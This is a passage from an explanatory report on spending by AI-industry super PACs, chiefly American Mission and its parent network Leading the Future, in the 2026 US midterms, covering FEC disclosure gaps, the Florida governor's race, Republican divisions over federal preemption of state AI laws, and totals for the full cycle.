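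The complaint did not change how American Mission reported its spending. Its filing of 25 July still lists Summit Ridge as the payee for text messages and media production. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, by October American Mission had reported spending $17.4 million through Summit Ridge, and Think Big had spent $21.3 million through Lantern. The total, $38.7 million, is more than three times the amount in the complaint. Sledge puts the total for the two companies more cautiously, at "more than $30 million".

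### What voters can learn from the filings

American Mission's 24/48-hour reports describe the purpose of each payment in a few words, such as "media placement". They do not show who wrote or filmed an advertisement, which stations or websites ran it, or how much Summit Ridge kept for itself. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, told Sledge that the vendors working for the two super PACs may not want to appear in FEC reports.

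Other records supply some of the missing information. Television stations must post details of their political advertising sales online, and Google's public archive shows many of the online ads. Neither source covers text messages or shows what Summit Ridge charged for its own work. A list of subcontractors might also explain the difference between American Mission's reported spending on Gober and AdImpact's estimate.

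The missing names also make it harder to check that American Mission is independent of the candidates it supports. Under FEC rules, an advertisement can count as coordinated if a super PAC and a campaign use the same vendor and the vendor draws on the campaign's private plans. Reporters and rival candidates can usually look for shared vendors by comparing the super PAC's filings with the campaign's, but American Mission's filings list only Summit Ridge for its advertising. Campaign Legal Center does not accuse American Mission of coordinating with any campaign.

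## Florida, Republican opponents and the November election

### The governor's race in Florida

Leading the Future also used the American Mission name in a state election. On 4 March 2026 it sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee supporting Byron Donalds. Donalds is a Republican congressman running for governor with Trump's endorsement. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, calls Florida a hotspot in the state-level fight over AI regulation. State committees report their spending to Florida's election authorities, so American Mission's federal totals don't include this money.

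Florida's departing governor, Ron DeSantis, is one of the best-known Republican opponents of federal preemption. In November 2025 he said that stripping states of the power to regulate AI was a subsidy to big technology companies. The next month he proposed a state law that would give parents more control over their children's use of chatbots, along with measures to stop data centres from raising other customers' electricity bills. Because a governor can sign or veto such laws, the industry has good reason to care who succeeds DeSantis as long as Congress leaves the states free to regulate.

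Donalds was an unreliable ally on this question. On 1 June, three months after the $3 million transfer, he broke with Trump over who should regulate AI, according to Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026). Trump wanted a single national standard, so Donalds presumably favoured a larger role for the states. On the same day, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

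Soule (2026) reported in *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* that by July, AI was part of the governor's race through both political spending and arguments over data centres. On 17 August, the day before the primary, Birnbaum (2026) described in *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* how groups on both sides of the regulation fight were spending heavily to influence Donalds himself. An election result cannot measure the value of that spending to the donors, because that value would depend on which AI bills Donalds signed if he became governor.

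### What divides Republicans on preemption

Republican supporters of preemption mainly cite competition with China. Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country needed one federal standard instead of fifty state regimes, or China would easily catch up. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, compares AI to the internet of the 1990s, which he says American companies came to dominate because federal regulation was light. Supporters also see AI as interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. They say that without a national law, California and a few other Democratic states will in practice write the rules for everyone.

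Their opponents cite states' rights. In June 2025, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked Congress to drop the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman from Georgia, had voted for the budget bill that contained the moratorium, but later said she had not known about it and would have voted no because it violated states' rights. American Mission later supported Clay Fuller in the special election for her old seat.

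Child safety and distrust of technology companies are also major reasons for Republican opposition. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Cruz on the moratorium and then abandoned it, saying Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children online. The threats DeSantis said states needed to guard against included apps that prey on children and the censorship of political speech, an old conservative complaint against the large platforms.

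Trump tried to meet part of this objection. In his executive order of December 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a draft national law, but he said the draft should leave state child-safety laws alone. That concession can win over only Republicans who trust Congress to deal with everything else. Blackburn demanded national protections before preemption. The China argument also has a weak point, because it depends on how much state laws would slow American developers, which varies greatly from law to law.

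The two AI networks are closer than this quarrel suggests. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online. When Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action, it said the group opposed freezing state progress "without adequate federal safeguards", a position that leaves room for a strict enough national law.

### Groups competing for Republican voters

Public First's super PAC for Republican races, Defending Our Values, gives Republicans who favour AI safeguards a source of campaign money. Anthropic is involved only indirectly. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit Public First Action, on condition that the money not go towards elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the Public First super PAC network, according to Sledge.

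The condition on Anthropic's gift keeps that money out of campaign advertising, but a grant for public education can still free other donors' money for elections. Outsiders cannot check how much this happens, because Public First Action does not publish its donors. Brad Carson, one of Public First's leaders, says employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X have also contributed. The link to Anthropic is a liability with some Republicans. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to get regulation that would favour it.

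In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That is nearly as much as American Mission spent on federal candidates in the whole cycle.

American Mission also had competitors on the industry's side. The largest by reported funds was the pro-Trump group Innovation Council, which Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, calls Innovation Council Action. In March it was reported to have about $100 million for candidates aligned with Trump. But White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reviews the competitive November races and mentions no spending by the group.

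A smaller conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, was more active. It spent just over $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan's Senate race, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa, all of whom lost. In Kansas it bought an ad for Senator Roger Marshall, who also lost. The ad promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit".

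As in the primaries, American Mission and Defending Our Values are not known to have backed opposing candidates in the general election. Their parent networks did oppose each other in Florida's 25th congressional district, where Leading the Future spent through Think Big instead of American Mission. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, found that Defending Our Values spent $857,426 on the Republican, Scott Singer, while Think Big spent $259,574 on the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz won by 51.5% to 46.4%. The White House had feared from the start that Leading the Future's money would help Democrats in this way.

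### Why the network held back in the autumn

The AI groups spent less on the general election than on the primaries, although Axios had expected in July that their biggest spending would come in the general election. For The Intercept, Sledge combined FEC spending records with independent ratings of how close each race was. The two AI networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by 26 October, with $7.4 million of that coming from Leading the Future and $1.1 million from Public First. Just 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

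The 5% is a share of all their spending, including the primaries. It comes to about $3 million, or roughly a third of what they had spent on the general election. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's article, gives a similar share for Leading the Future alone. By the ratings of the analytics site FiftyPlusOne, 31% of its $7.4 million had gone to competitive races, and the network's only involvement in such races was its support for Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina.

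American Mission's spending on two nominees it had backed supports the finding. It had helped Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina win their primaries. Both then faced close races in November, but American Mission spent no more on either of them. Guardrails Alliance, a group calling for stronger AI regulation, spent $612,000 opposing Buckhout.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Plenty of polling supports him. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a CNN poll from September in which over 75% of respondents had fears and concerns about the growth of AI, and a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their community. In a Data for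 Progress poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who they knew had help from an AI super PAC. However, Guardrails Alliance paid for that poll, and people often overstate how much one fact would change their vote.

Sledge offered another explanation in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). He said the networks were backing many candidates in safe seats and the goal may have been "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. White argues similarly in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) that in safe races crypto and AI super PACs are rewarding loyalty and improving their win rates. This fits American Mission well, because it had backed likely winners since the spring.

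Buying goodwill explains why American Mission supported safe candidates, but not why it gave no further support to Flint and Buckhout. It was not short of money, since the network reported $34 million in cash shortly before the election. Public hostility better explains the lack of further support. The network's support for both parties may also have been a reason, because helping a Republican win a contested race means a Democrat loses, and that may alienate some of the network's Democratic allies.

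The network may also have been saving money for later fights, or moving its effort elsewhere. In September, *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reported that the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, had announced $50 million for campaigns in favour of data centres, starting in three battleground states. A nonprofit can pay for such campaigns without naming its donors, which would be attractive if the donors' names had become a problem. A spokesman for Public First, a rival with an interest in making the network look weak, told Sledge that Leading the Future was "going dark" and that its biggest backers were leaving.

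### Darline Graham in South Carolina

Graham's race was the exception to the network's caution. She joined the Senate in July 2026, filling the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, whom American Mission had supported in the June primary. American Mission backed her in a new Republican primary runoff and the general election. In an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers."

Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, made the nickname "Data Center Darline" a theme of her campaign. On her website *Data Center Darline*, Andrews told voters that a pro-AI super PAC had spent over $1.1 million to elect Graham, and named Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as the donors. American Mission's advertisements seldom mentioned AI, but Andrews could use its FEC filings to raise the subject.

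In mid-October the network's new data-centre super PAC, Building the Future, began running ads. At the end of the month a New York Times/Siena poll showed both candidates at 48%. Sataua puts the two committees' spending on Graham at $4,801,981, the most the industry spent on a competitive general-election race. Building the Future spent about $2.5 million over the whole cycle, so American Mission's share was at least $2.3 million. That is about twice American Mission's next-largest total, the $1.2 million that Citation Needed lists for Julia Letlow in Louisiana.

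The network may have felt it could not abandon her. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports White's view that these super PACs spend largely to send a message to other candidates. If the industry had let a senator lose her seat after she publicly defended data centres, other politicians would have learned not to do the same.

Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7%. The AI money gave her a line of attack, but nobody can say whether Graham lost because of it. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), Democrats won control of Congress that night and took Senate seats in Kansas, Iowa and Texas. Graham might therefore have lost even without the AI money. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same day.

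### Results and full-cycle totals

Flint and Buckhout lost too. Flint conceded while trailing 51.5% to 45.7%, and Buckhout conceded while trailing the incumbent, Don Davis, by about 50.1% to 46.8%. Arizona's 1st district, where American Mission had supported Jay Feely in the primary, was still too close to call on 4 November.

American Mission, like other crypto and AI super PACs, did better in safe seats than in competitive races. White (2026) concluded in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that these groups were undefeated in races they were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races backed losers. Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive ones.

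In early December, Citation Needed's tracker put American Mission's spending for the cycle at $16.3 million. Subtracting Sledge's primary figures from the tracker's totals gives an estimate of what each committee spent after the primaries.

| Committee | Primaries | After the primaries | Full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Mission | $10.2 million | $6.1 million | $16.3 million |
| Think Big | $17.2 million | $1.5 million | $18.7 million |
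| Building the Future | $0 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Total | $27.4 million | $10.1 million | $37.5 million |

The $10.1 million agrees with Wired's estimate, which Stan cites, that the network spent about $10 million on the general election. American Mission's share is a little uncertain because Sledge counted about $540,000 for Hern and Kurt Alme as primary spending, although it probably came after their primaries. The $6.1 million also includes some money for Graham's runoff.

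Wired also found that most of the network's general-election money went to safe seats. Most of the races it funded were for safe seats, but they received only slightly more than half of the money because Graham alone received nearly half. The money favored the president's party by a much wider margin, despite the White House's fears in 2025. Republicans received about $8.6 million of the $10.1 million, even though Leading the Future had given American Mission and Think Big equal amounts up to June.

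The tracker's totals also strongly suggest that American Mission spent little or nothing against Democrats in the autumn. They show that the network spent $8.2 million against Democrats, and Think Big's campaign against Alex Bores accounts for all of it, to the nearest $100,000. They show no spending against Republicans.

Sledge reported that American Mission had paid Summit Ridge Media Group $17.4 million by October, more than the $16.3 million in the tracker. The tracker counts only independent expenditures, while the payments to Summit Ridge also cover consulting and other overhead, and perhaps advertising paid for in advance. The tracker now shows $5.2 million for Graham, compared with Sataua's figure of $4.8 million. The difference is close to the $374,286 that American Mission spent on her brother, so the tracker may have combined their totals.

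The tracker lists the network's remaining cash as $0, which is almost certainly a missing entry. Donors had given the network's federal committees nearly $76 million, about twice what those committees spent on independent expenditures. Wired's figure of just over $20 million in remaining cash is more plausible. It would leave about $18 million for everything else, including staff, polling and the $3 million for Florida. The committees' post-election reports to the FEC, due on 3 December, should give the exact balance.
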